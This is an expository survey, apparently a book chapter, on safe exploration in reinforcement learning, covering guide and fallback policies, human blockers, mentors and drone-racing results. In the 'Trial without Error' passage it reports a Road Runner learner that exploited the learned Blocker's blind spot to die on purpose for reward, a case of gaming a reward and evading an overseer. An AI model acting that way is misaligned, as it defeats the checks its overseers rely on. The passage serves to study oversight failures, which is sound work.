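PI-SRL limits how far each action may depart from the baseline. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) instead limits how much of each episode the learner controls. A fixed baseline, called the guide policy, acts for the first $h$ steps, and the learner acts for the rest.

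At first $h$ is about the number of steps the guide needs for the whole task, so the learner starts close to the goal. Every few thousand training steps, the program tests the guide and learner together. If the recent average is close enough to the best so far, the program reduces $h$. Eventually the learner acts alone from the start of the task.

Starting the learner from a copy of the baseline is simpler, but it often fails with methods that estimate the value of each action, because a policy does not come with those estimates. Uchendu and colleagues showed that a learner with a good policy and untrained value estimates soon gets worse, since the estimates push it towards bad changes.

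To show how many attempts a guide can save, they used a step-by-step version of the lock with two-position switches. At each of $H$ steps, only one of two actions is right. A single mistake makes the attempt fail, and the only reward comes after the last step. Without a guide, an epsilon-greedy learner again needs about $2^H$ attempts, which is about a billion for thirty steps.

A guide that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the first 29 steps in about 5 per cent of attempts. The learner then has an even chance of choosing the last action correctly. Once the learner knows that action, the guide can stop one step earlier. If the learner remembers each right action, learning the whole sequence takes about 400 attempts on average.

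The general result for an epsilon-greedy learner with a guide, in a task with $S$ states and $A$ actions, is that after $T$ episodes it falls short of the best policy by at most the order of

$$\frac{C\,H^{7/3}\,S^{1/3}A^{1/3}}{T^{1/3}}$$

Halving the shortfall takes eight times as many episodes, but the number no longer doubles with each additional step. This depends on $C$, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the guide does. For the 90 per cent guide, $C$ is about 21. For a guide that chooses at random, it is $2^{29}$, and the number of episodes again grows exponentially with the number of steps. The guide may choose poor actions, but it has to reach the states that the best policy visits. Optimistic methods related to R-max can also avoid this exponential growth without a guide, but Uchendu and colleagues point out that these methods require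 estimates of their own uncertainty, which are hard to obtain with large neural networks.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to lift objects using camera images. With only 20 demonstrations, a program that copied them lifted an object in 19 per cent of attempts, while the jump-start learner reached 91 per cent after further practice. With 20,000 demonstrations, the copying program reached 92 per cent and the jump-start learner 95 per cent. A jump start does not always help. In a door-opening task with a simulated hand and the full set of prior data, the jump-start learner scored 28.5, while the same learning algorithm without a jump start scored 50.2.

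Choosing $h$ at random in each episode gave about the same final performance on the grasping tasks, although learning was slower at first. The benefit may therefore come mostly from the states the guide reaches, and less from the gradual handover. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the idea to landing a rocket and reports that success depends on how long the guide acts. Changing that length also changes the states in which the learner starts.

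A jump start reduces how much a learner needs to explore, but it doesn't necessarily make exploration safer. After the handover, nothing keeps the learner's actions close to the guide's. If a pilot hovered a helicopter and then handed it to an untrained policy for the last few seconds, the policy could crash it. Uchendu and colleagues ran their reported experiments in simulation, where the arm could drop objects without causing damage.

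### What a small search region leaves out

The simplest way to stay near a baseline is to put fixed limits on the inputs. In *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, Lazic and colleagues (2018) let a learner vary a data centre's cooling inputs at random within limits set by the operators. Fixed limits suit a data centre because temperatures change slowly enough for someone to notice a mistake and correct it. They are less suitable for a helicopter, where a small stick movement that is safe in a level hover can be dangerous if the helicopter is already tilting that way. They also rule out good policies that need larger inputs.

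PI-SRL has no fixed limits of this kind. It can move far from the baseline through many small changes, but each change has to look like an improvement. García and Fernández's car-parking task shows where this fails. The baseline reaches the garage by driving the long way round an obstacle, although there is a shorter route on the other side. With $\sigma = 0.0009$ the car never hit anything, but its performance stayed close to the baseline's. With $\sigma = 0.09$ it found the shorter route and earned about 29 per cent more reward than the baseline would have, but it averaged 79 collisions in 500 trials.

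A route cannot shift gradually from one side of an obstacle to the other without passing through it, so the learner needs a large deviation to get across, which small noise almost never produces. A single draw gives an action more than six standard deviations above the stored one about once in a billion times.

Hovering suits this kind of exploration because the best states lie around the target, far from the limits that count as a crash. As PI-SRL improves, its known states therefore also move away from danger. Aerobatics, like parking, is less favourable. A learner that starts from a hover cannot reach a flip by tilting a little further each time and holding the new angle, because a helicopter on its side has nothing to hold it up. The Stanford team instead gave its controller a path for the whole flip.

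The distance rule can also be a poor guide to danger. In another parking experiment, García and Fernández set $\sigma$ to zero, so the learner took no risks of its own, and tripled the random disturbance to the steering. The car had not collided under the earlier conditions, but now it did so repeatedly. The rule counts a state as known if the car has been near it before, but those earlier visits are little help in predicting what will happen there when conditions change. A helicopter that learned in light wind could have the same problem in a storm.

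The opposite mistake is less harmful but slows learning. Many unfamiliar states are safe, and whenever the baseline takes over in one, the learner loses a chance to try something better.

The distance also depends heavily on the units, because the formula adds squared differences in metres, metres per second and rates of rotation as if they were the same kind of quantity. Orientation is represented by three of the four numbers in a quaternion, a way of writing a rotation. At a tilt of 30 degrees, these three numbers differ from level flight by only $\sin 15^\circ$, or about 0.26. If the learner uses all the quantities unscaled, as the formula suggests, a helicopter tilted to the crash limit but otherwise in a perfect hover lies within the threshold of 0.3 and counts as known. In practice, it would rarely tilt that far without its speed and rotation changing too, and those differences would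 usually push the distance past the threshold.

García and Fernández acknowledge that this distance is unsuitable for many problems, and they chose tasks where it had already worked. They also suggest adding a way to detect known states that can lead directly to a failure. Better scaling would help with both problems, but no distance can reflect something the state leaves out, such as the strain that broke the first Stanford helicopter's rotor head.

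## Handing control back to a safe policy or a person

A learner that stays near its baseline can miss good behaviour farther away. It can explore more freely if a trusted backup, such as a tested policy or a person, takes over before a mistake becomes irreversible.

### Why a fixed override is not enough

The simplest safeguard is a hard-coded override, such as a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. Such overrides cover only the failures their designers foresaw, and a program that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

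Even "too low" is hard to define. A helicopter that is sinking at speed $v$, and can brake at a rate $a$ after a delay $\tau$, needs a height of at least

$$h = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, a helicopter needs 3.5 metres to stop its descent if it is sinking at 5 metres per second, and 12 metres if it is sinking at 10. An override at 4 metres would therefore save only the slower helicopter, while one at 12 metres would save both but prevent the learner from ever practising a landing. The rule also has to depend on which way up the helicopter is, because the collective setting that lifts an upright helicopter pushes an inverted one into the ground. A designer can add speed and attitude to the rule, but each addition requires knowing how the helicopter behaves close to a crash, where flight data is scarcest.

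### Keeping a way home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how novice pilots of model helicopters barely lift off, put the helicopter straight back down, and try the other controls while they are still low enough to land safely by shutting it off. They don't need a list of dangers to do this. The paper turns their habit into a general rule of exploring only where getting back remains likely.

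In their version, the learner has a belief $\beta$, which gives a probability to each possible set of dynamics $P$. It leaves a home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy, and at a random time $T$ someone recalls it. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\left[\Pr\left(\pi_r \text{ reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_T \mid P\right)\right] \ge \delta$$

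A simpler definition of safety, such as a list of safe states and actions, fails because the same action can be safe as part of one plan and fatal as part of another. Requiring only that a way home certainly exists also fails, because a learner may know that one of two passages leads home but not which one, and the wrong choice may trap it.

Planning with the average of all possible dynamics fails too. Suppose a door either always opens when pushed or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, each push independently has a one-half chance of opening it, so ten pushes almost certainly succeed. In reality, if the first push fails, the other nine will too, so the chance of success is still one half.

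Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle into an environment that a learner must cross to get home. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, at least one of which must be true. The conditions share variables, so making one clause true may make another false. In the environment, each clause is a stage with three doors, and a door opens only if its condition is true. A learner that doesn't know the variables' values has some chance of getting home only if the puzzle has a solution, so finding out whether it has a chance is as hard as solving the puzzle.

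Their practical algorithm uses the average model after all, but with a penalty for each uncertain transition:

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\left[\min\left(0,\; P(s'|s,a) - \mathbb{E}_\beta[P(s'|s,a)]\right)\right]$$

With this penalty, the calculated chance of return is never higher than the true one. Suppose that a rover has dropped off a ledge and has an 80 per cent chance of being able to climb back. If it can't, trying again won't help. The penalty for each attempt is $-2\times0.8\times0.2 = -0.32$, and the calculated chance of return $v$ satisfies

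$$v = -0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2\,v$$

which gives $v = 0.6$. The calculation doubles the true risk of being stranded, from 20 to 40 per cent. The learner will therefore refuse some trips that are safe enough, but it will not accept one that is too risky under its belief.

The algorithm first finds the best return policy in the penalised model. It then looks for the most informative exploration policy whose calculated chance of return stays above $\delta$. Many exploration methods, including R-max, add a bonus for unfamiliar actions, and the constraint can be added to any of them.

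Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on a simulated rover in a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The table shows how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
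|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained explorer learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. An explorer that used the average model without the penalty did just as badly, even when the required chance was 0.98.

The required chance applies to each plan, not to the whole expedition. The algorithm replans after every step and treats the current position as the new home, so small risks can add up over thousands of steps. Planning is fast enough for a slow rover but not for a helicopter that needs fifty decisions a second.

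### SOOPER: a cautious policy and a cost budget

A learner can hand control to a policy it already trusts instead of computing a way back to safety. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy, called the prior, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Its algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), lets the learner act as long as the prior could still take over and finish the episode safely.

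SOOPER defines safety with a budget. Step $t$ has a cost $c_t = c(s_t,a_t)$ as well as a reward, and the expected total cost, discounted in the same way as the reward, must stay within a limit $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\right] \le d$$

Because the cost is separate from the reward, a learner cannot make up for a collision by reaching its goal faster.

After $n$ episodes, the learner has a dynamics model and an estimate $\sigma_n(s,a)$ of how uncertain the model is about each state and action. In practice the model is a group of neural networks, and the uncertainty is the amount by which their predictions differ. The learner uses the model to estimate the cost of taking an action now and leaving all later actions to the prior:

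$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\left(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\lVert\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\right)\,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

The term with $\lambda$ makes the estimate pessimistic by treating uncertainty as an extra cost. If $C_t$ is the discounted cost so far, the learner may take its proposed action $a_t$ only if

$$C_t + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Otherwise the prior takes over and keeps control until the episode ends. In PI-SRL, the baseline instead returns control as soon as the helicopter is back in a known state.

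Suppose that a car has a budget of 5 and a discount of 0.99. After 100 steps it has used up 2 units, and the learner proposes to cut close to an obstacle. The model predicts a further cost of 6 if the prior takes over right afterwards, and the uncertainty adds 1.5. Since $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.366, the total is

$$2 + 0.366\times7.5 \approx 4.75$$

and the learner may go ahead. If the uncertainty had added 3 instead, the total would have been about 5.29, and the prior would have taken over. More data about driving near obstacles could reduce the uncertainty and so allow the same action in a later episode.

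This rule keeps the expected cost within the budget. The learner takes an action only if the prior policy could take over immediately afterwards without exceeding the budget. If the next proposed action fails this test, the prior takes over, and the previous test has already ensured that the budget covers the handover. No earlier test covers the start of the episode, so the prior must be able to stay within the budget from there on its own.

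### Optimism inside the model

The switching rule determines only when the learner must stop. SOOPER teaches it what to try by training its policy inside the dynamics model, where dangerous actions cause no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the prior, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from that point. This encourages the learner to avoid handovers whenever it can do better than the prior by itself.

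The learner also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This makes uncertain actions more attractive during planning, though they are harder to approve in the real world. R-max is optimistic in the same way but has no safety check to limit it. SOOPER explores and pursues the task at the same time, whereas many earlier safe methods at first explored only to gather information and could perform arbitrarily badly until they began pursuing the task.

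Wendl and colleagues proved that, with a high probability chosen in advance, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also bounded the regret over $N$ episodes, measured against the best safe policy:

$$R(N) \le O\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right)$$

Here $\Gamma$ measures how much the learner could still find out about the dynamics from that many observations. Ignoring logarithms, the average loss per episode falls to zero if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. Otherwise, the bound grows at least as fast as the number of episodes.

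The proofs assume that the noise is normally distributed and that the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known limits on how fast. The true dynamics must belong to a known class of functions, which is again a form of realizability, and the model's uncertainty estimates must be reliable. The prior must stay within the budget under every set of dynamics that seems plausible at the start, and each episode must begin with a reset. The version that ran on hardware used a group of neural networks, whose uncertainty estimates aren't guaranteed to be reliable, so the theorem doesn't fully cover it.

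The guarantee also limits only the average cost, so it doesn't rule out a crash. If a crash has a cost of 100 and the budget is 5, up to one episode in twenty could end in a crash. Discounting gives later crashes even less weight. At sixty steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a crash ten seconds into the episode has only 0.24 per cent of the weight of one at the start. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and guarantees for particular states as open problems.

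### Trials with a race car

The researchers tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that made sixty decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the motion-capture system and in the car's response to commands made the task harder. The prior came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five training runs with different random seeds, the learner stayed within the cost limit throughout and ended with about twice the prior's reward.

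In a second trial, the prior came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, about ten minutes of data. Over five more runs, the learner again improved on the prior without exceeding the limit.

These results are unusually relevant to the helicopter because the learning took place on a real, fast machine. But collisions counted towards the limit in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre and still stay within the limit. A car can also stop after a mistake, whereas a helicopter has to keep flying.

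The prior helped prevent accidents and also sped up learning. When Wendl and colleagues replaced it with a hand-written rule that only braked in a simulated navigation task, the learner stayed within the limit but improved more slowly, probably because a stopped robot collects no useful data about how to reach the goal. In other simulated tasks, the learner needed the prior less often as training went on.

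### Learning from interrupted episodes

A learner that trains inside a model can treat a handover as the end of an episode, but one without a model has to learn from real episodes in which a fallback policy chose some of the actions. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this correctly for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected.

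PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by the policy it is training, the learner. When a walking robot leans too far and a recovery policy catches it, treating the recovery policy's actions as the learner's own means updating the learner based on choices it didn't make. A standard correction weights each action by the learner's probability density for that action divided by the recovery policy's. But many recovery policies always choose the same action in a given state, so they have no probability density to divide by.

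SafeExplorer instead leaves the recovery's actions out of the update but keeps their results. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the region in which the learner is in control, the correct direction for adjusting its parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal{R}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right]$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of the whole episode, including the part under the recovery policy. The recovery's action probabilities drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$. The learner still bears the consequences of needing a rescue, since in the experiments it earned no task reward during one.

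$J^{\text{mix}}$ measures the combined performance of the learner and the recovery policy, so a learner can score well while relying on rescues. SafeExplorer therefore also trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only on successful rescues. It gradually enlarges the region where the learner is in control.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with ten runs each. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The last column also includes the falls during the recovery policy's training and assigns them all to one training run.

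| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column is the fairer measure for anyone who has no recovery policy yet. Even 830 falls would probably be too many for a real robot, and the researchers do not claim that the method is ready for hardware. At the end of training, the recovery policy still controlled Go1 for about 5 per cent of its steps.

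The recovery policy for Ant, a simulated walker, completed only 70 to 91 per cent of its rescues. SafeExplorer still reached the target reward in all ten runs, whereas versions that didn't restrict imitation to successful rescues reached it in at most two. But a poor enough recovery policy can be worse than none. In trials with another simulated walker, poor recovery policies caused about three times as many falls as PPO had without any recovery.

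### A person who blocks dangerous actions

People can recognise many dangers that nobody has written into a cost function. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch a learner play Atari games and block every catastrophic action before it took effect, substituting a safe one. The learner received a penalty for each blocked action. After four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it replaced the person for the rest of the training.

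The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

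An early version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner, where a player can collect more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran to the top right corner of the screen, where the scene looked unlike the Blocker's training images, and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The researchers spent twenty minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of twenty. A planner can exploit errors in a dynamics model in much the same way as the learner exploited the Blocker's errors.

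The experiments also showed why a penalty can't replace the Blocker. When Saunders and colleagues stopped blocking actions in Pong but kept a large penalty, the learner never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. After avoiding them for a while, it seemed to forget the penalty and had to cause another catastrophe to relearn it.

The main obstacle is the amount of human time, which they calculate as

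$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one frame, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the Blocker, and $\rho$ is the number of frames the person sees for each attempt. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. But once the learner had become good at avoiding catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such a learner would have taken about 110 days of watching. The Blocker takes longer to train with a safer learner because the learner makes fewer mistakes for it to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, a learner may take 100 million frames to find all the dangerous ledges, and the researchers estimate that the person would have to watch for at least a year.

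This kind of oversight also requires a slow environment. A person took 0.8 seconds to judge one frame of Pong, and a helicopter controller makes forty decisions in that time. The Stanford safety pilot could therefore take over the flight but could not approve each action.

People still do much of this work in robot learning. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that the operator generally has to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its system gives these jobs to a second learner that trains alongside the first, and keeps human takeover as a backstop. The Road Runner experiment suggests that the backstop is worth keeping, because a learned overseer can have blind spots that the other learner finds.

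### Learners that ask before acting

An overseer would have less work if the learner asked for help only when it needed it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this can work. At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The learner aims to avoid catastrophe over all the steps nearly as well as the mentor would.

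The learner needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the researchers assume that

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. In other words, advice for one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

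This assumption alone is not enough. The researchers proved that if the proportion of steps at which a learner asks its mentor falls to zero, in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, two possible actions and a million steps, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It has no information about at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. With $L = 1$, a wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe on all of them is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

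The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that could be learned if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and also whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen in a similar situation. The learner then makes few wrong predictions, and those it acts on carry little risk because the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation. As runs get longer, the extra risk of catastrophe and the proportion of steps on which the learner asks both approach zero.

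In this setting the researchers judged the learner only on whether it avoided catastrophe. In the 2025 sequel, Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee to reward, in MDPs where mistakes can be permanent. A learner without help cannot have this guarantee, because it cannot tell whether an untried action is disastrous or excellent. The Cohen, Catt and Hutter theorem rests on the same problem. A learner that can ask a mentor does not have to try the action to find out.

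The safety guarantee also leads to a guarantee about reward. The algorithm observes only the mentor's answers, never its payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever the payoffs are. Its safety guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the assumption above. One such definition counts departing from the mentor's path as a catastrophe. Applied to that definition, the guarantee implies that the learner stays close to the mentor's path and so earns nearly the mentor's reward.

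The practical problem is the number of questions. The bound on this number grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ for the 2024 algorithm and as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ for the 2025 one, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2025 bound over a million steps is about 3 per cent of the steps when $n = 1$, but 59 per cent when $n = 12$, the number of state variables of a helicopter. At fifty decisions a second, a million steps is more than five and a half hours of flying. Because this is only an upper bound, a learner with a good measure of similarity might need far fewer questions, but the bound guarantees little relief for the mentor of a helicopter.

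Both guarantees are also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would crash, the learner may crash too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no reliably safe mentor.

### A fallback that works in time

All of these methods need a fallback that works from the state in which the learner calls it and acts quickly enough to prevent the damage. SOOPER's prior, for example, may be safe from the usual starting states, but the learner can hand over in a state the prior would never have reached by itself. The pessimistic cost estimate is supposed to account for this, but it relies on a model that may have been trained on little data from such states.

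In the theory of asking for help, the mentor always answers before the learner acts. If a real mentor took 0.8 seconds to answer, a helicopter sinking at 5 metres per second would fall 4 metres in that time. Some damage also happens without warning, as it did to the rotor head of the first Stanford helicopter.

Engineers can test a fallback before they rely on it. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before training on the task begins. For a helicopter, engineers would have to put the aircraft into unsafe states on purpose. Any failed recovery could destroy it, so most of the testing would have to take place in a simulator.

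## Simulators and demonstrations in robot learning today

A learner can now make tens of thousands of simulated flights in under an hour, and it can explore at random because simulated crashes damage nothing. This removes one reason for using demonstrations. But the Stanford pilot's flights also supplied data for the dynamics model and showed what each manoeuvre should look like. A learner trained in simulation still needs an accurate simulator and a clear goal.

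### Swift

In drone racing, pilots steer quadcopters through a course of gates while watching live video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that learned to race by trial and error in a simulator.

Swift estimates its position and motion from a camera and motion sensors. A small neural network turns that estimate and the position of the next gate into a total thrust and rates of rotation, the same commands a human pilot gives. A conventional controller on the drone then sets the four motors.

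The network learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that SafeExplorer adapts, with 100 simulated drones flying at once. The main term of the reward was

$$r_t^{\text{prog}} = \lambda_1\left(d_{t-1} - d_t\right)$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the centre of the next gate at step $t$ and $\lambda_1$ is a weight. Between two gates these terms add up to the distance gained, so the drone cannot collect extra reward by flying back and forth. Smaller terms encouraged smooth commands and keeping the next gate in view. Hitting a gate cost 5 points and ended the episode.

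Training took 100 million steps and fifty minutes on one workstation. No episode lasted more than 1,500 steps, so there were at least 67,000 episodes, about as many as the learners in Barreto and colleagues' simulated hover needed before their performance levelled off. Each episode began at a random gate, so the learner did not have to fly the first half of the course well before it could practise the second.

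The simulator modeled some of the aerodynamics incorrectly and left out the errors in the drone's estimate of its own position. To measure both problems, the researchers flew the simulator-trained policy on the real track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. The dynamics errors were largely repeatable, so the researchers could predict the error in a new state by averaging the errors in the five most similar recorded states. The position-estimate errors varied more randomly, so the researchers modeled them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate random errors like the measured ones. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

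This resembles the Stanford loop of testing and refitting, except that a policy trained in a simulator, rather than a pilot, flew the first test. The loop also ended quickly, because performance hardly changed when Kaufmann and colleagues collected data from the corrected policy and trained again. Flights on the race track also supplied the coefficients of the simulator's aerodynamic model, so the 50 seconds were not the only real data.

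The corrections made a large difference in simulated tests. The researchers compared Swift with a policy trained in an idealised simulator, a policy trained with random variations, and a controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. When the tests included realistic aerodynamics or estimation errors, none of the three alternatives completed a lap. In a fairer comparison, where all four had the same data on estimation errors, the alternatives got further, but only Swift reliably finished the course.

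Swift, an autonomous drone, raced three human champions who had a week to practise on the track. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. An evenly matched drone would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21 per cent of the time, so the wins alone are weak evidence that Swift was better. Its fastest race was also half a second faster than the best human time. Part of its advantage was that it reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take 220 on average.

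Eight of Swift's ten losses came from collisions, four with a gate and four with its opponent. The other two came from flying too slowly. Human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, but Swift could not. Every collision in training had ended the episode, so the policy had never practised flying after one.

### The races of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League held a competition in which the organisers supplied the drones and banned motion capture. A team from Delft University of Technology won the main time trial and a knockout tournament against human champions. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's system.

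MonoRace also learned by PPO in a simulator, but its network sends commands to the motors 500 times a second with no conventional controller in between. The researchers estimated the simulator's parameters by linear regression on recordings of fast flight, as the Stanford team had done for its helicopter. They then changed every parameter at random at the start of each training episode, usually by up to 40 or 50 per cent, so the policy had to fly thousands of slightly different drones. Bagnell and Schneider's 2001 search for a helicopter controller used much the same idea.

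Swift's designers measured the simulator's errors instead of using this kind of randomisation. Randomising needs less precise measurement, which suited a competition without motion capture. On MonoRace's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the model by more than 30 per cent, but the drone still flew the course.

More robust networks fly more slowly, though. The Delft team trained several networks and named each after its best time in seconds. M23 earned no extra reward for flying towards a gate faster than 10 metres per second, and it completed 38 of its 43 real flights. The much faster M17 completed 5 of 7.

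The simulator predicted completion times well but was less useful for predicting crashes. In simulation, every network finished about 90 per cent of its flights. Seven real flights are too few to show that M17 did worse than that, but both of its crashes had a cause missing from the simulator. In tight turns, the acceleration and vibration exceeded the accelerometer's range, and the drone lost track of its position. The simulator had always given the network a perfect state estimate. The team solved the problem by using the dynamics model in place of the accelerometer whenever the two disagreed too much. M17 then completed all three remaining flights.

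Two of the Delft team's practices resemble the helicopter work. An early policy switched the motors almost entirely between their lowest and highest settings, which overheated them, so the researchers added a penalty for large changes in command, as the Stanford team had done. An impact could also shift the camera, so after a crash or repair the Delft team first flew a lap with one of its safer networks and used the images to work out the camera's new angle. The safer network served as a baseline policy for collecting data without the risks of racing.

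MonoRace reached about 100 kilometres per hour. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entry, which used separate modules for planning and control and reached 43.2 kilometres per hour in the same time trial. The teams' vision systems also differed, so learning may not account for the whole gap in speed.

MonoRace's best official time in the knockout rounds was 16.59 seconds, and the fastest human time was 19.14 seconds. But none of MonoRace's three human opponents finished the heat they lost, and MonoRace has no finishing time for the final either. So crashes decided the tournament at least as much as speed did.

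A human pilot won the next championship, in January 2026. Minchan Kim of South Korea beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (2026) reports that the institute's drone had flown the event's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, with the Delft team 0.8 seconds behind. Kim often let the drone lead at first, flew cleanly and waited for it to make a mistake. In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and did not recover.

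Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told Khaleej Times that Kim had crashed too but had managed to continue. She said unfamiliar lighting can confuse the drone's camera and another drone nearby can disturb its sensors. Her team trains with disturbances, but "you only discover the problems after the flight". A race between four autonomous drones supported her point. Two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off the course and only one finished.

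Together, the three events show that autonomous drones can match the best human pilots for speed on a known course, but people still cope better after something goes wrong. A faster simulator would not fix this by itself, because the designers of Swift and MonoRace chose to end each simulated flight at the first collision with a gate.

### Helicopters and conventional controllers

Reinforcement learning for helicopters has not had a similar public test. *Reinforcement Learning Based Methods for Generating Helicopter Autorotation Trajectories* (Joseph, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned policy with optimal control in simulation. Optimal control computes the best path from a mathematical model of the helicopter. The researchers first chose settings for the learning algorithm using a simpler problem, a powered descent in which the aircraft can only move up and down. The learned policy's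 landing time on this problem closely matched the optimal one.

For autorotation, the researchers compared height-velocity diagrams, which show the combinations of height and speed from which a helicopter can land safely after its engine fails. The two methods gave comparable paths. The researchers also studied how each method crashed in the part of the diagram that pilots call the deadman zone, where an engine failure is likely to end in a crash. No pilot could reasonably demonstrate these flights, so a simulator has a clear advantage.

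Joseph and colleagues see the learned policy as an alternative that could run in real time. The conventional method also found solutions more easily when it started from a path the learner had produced. However, agreement between the methods shows only that the learner solved the simulated problem well. If the model is inaccurate about how quickly the rotor loses speed, both methods can be wrong even when they agree. The Stanford helicopter's 25 landings remain more direct evidence that a computer can land a real helicopter this way.

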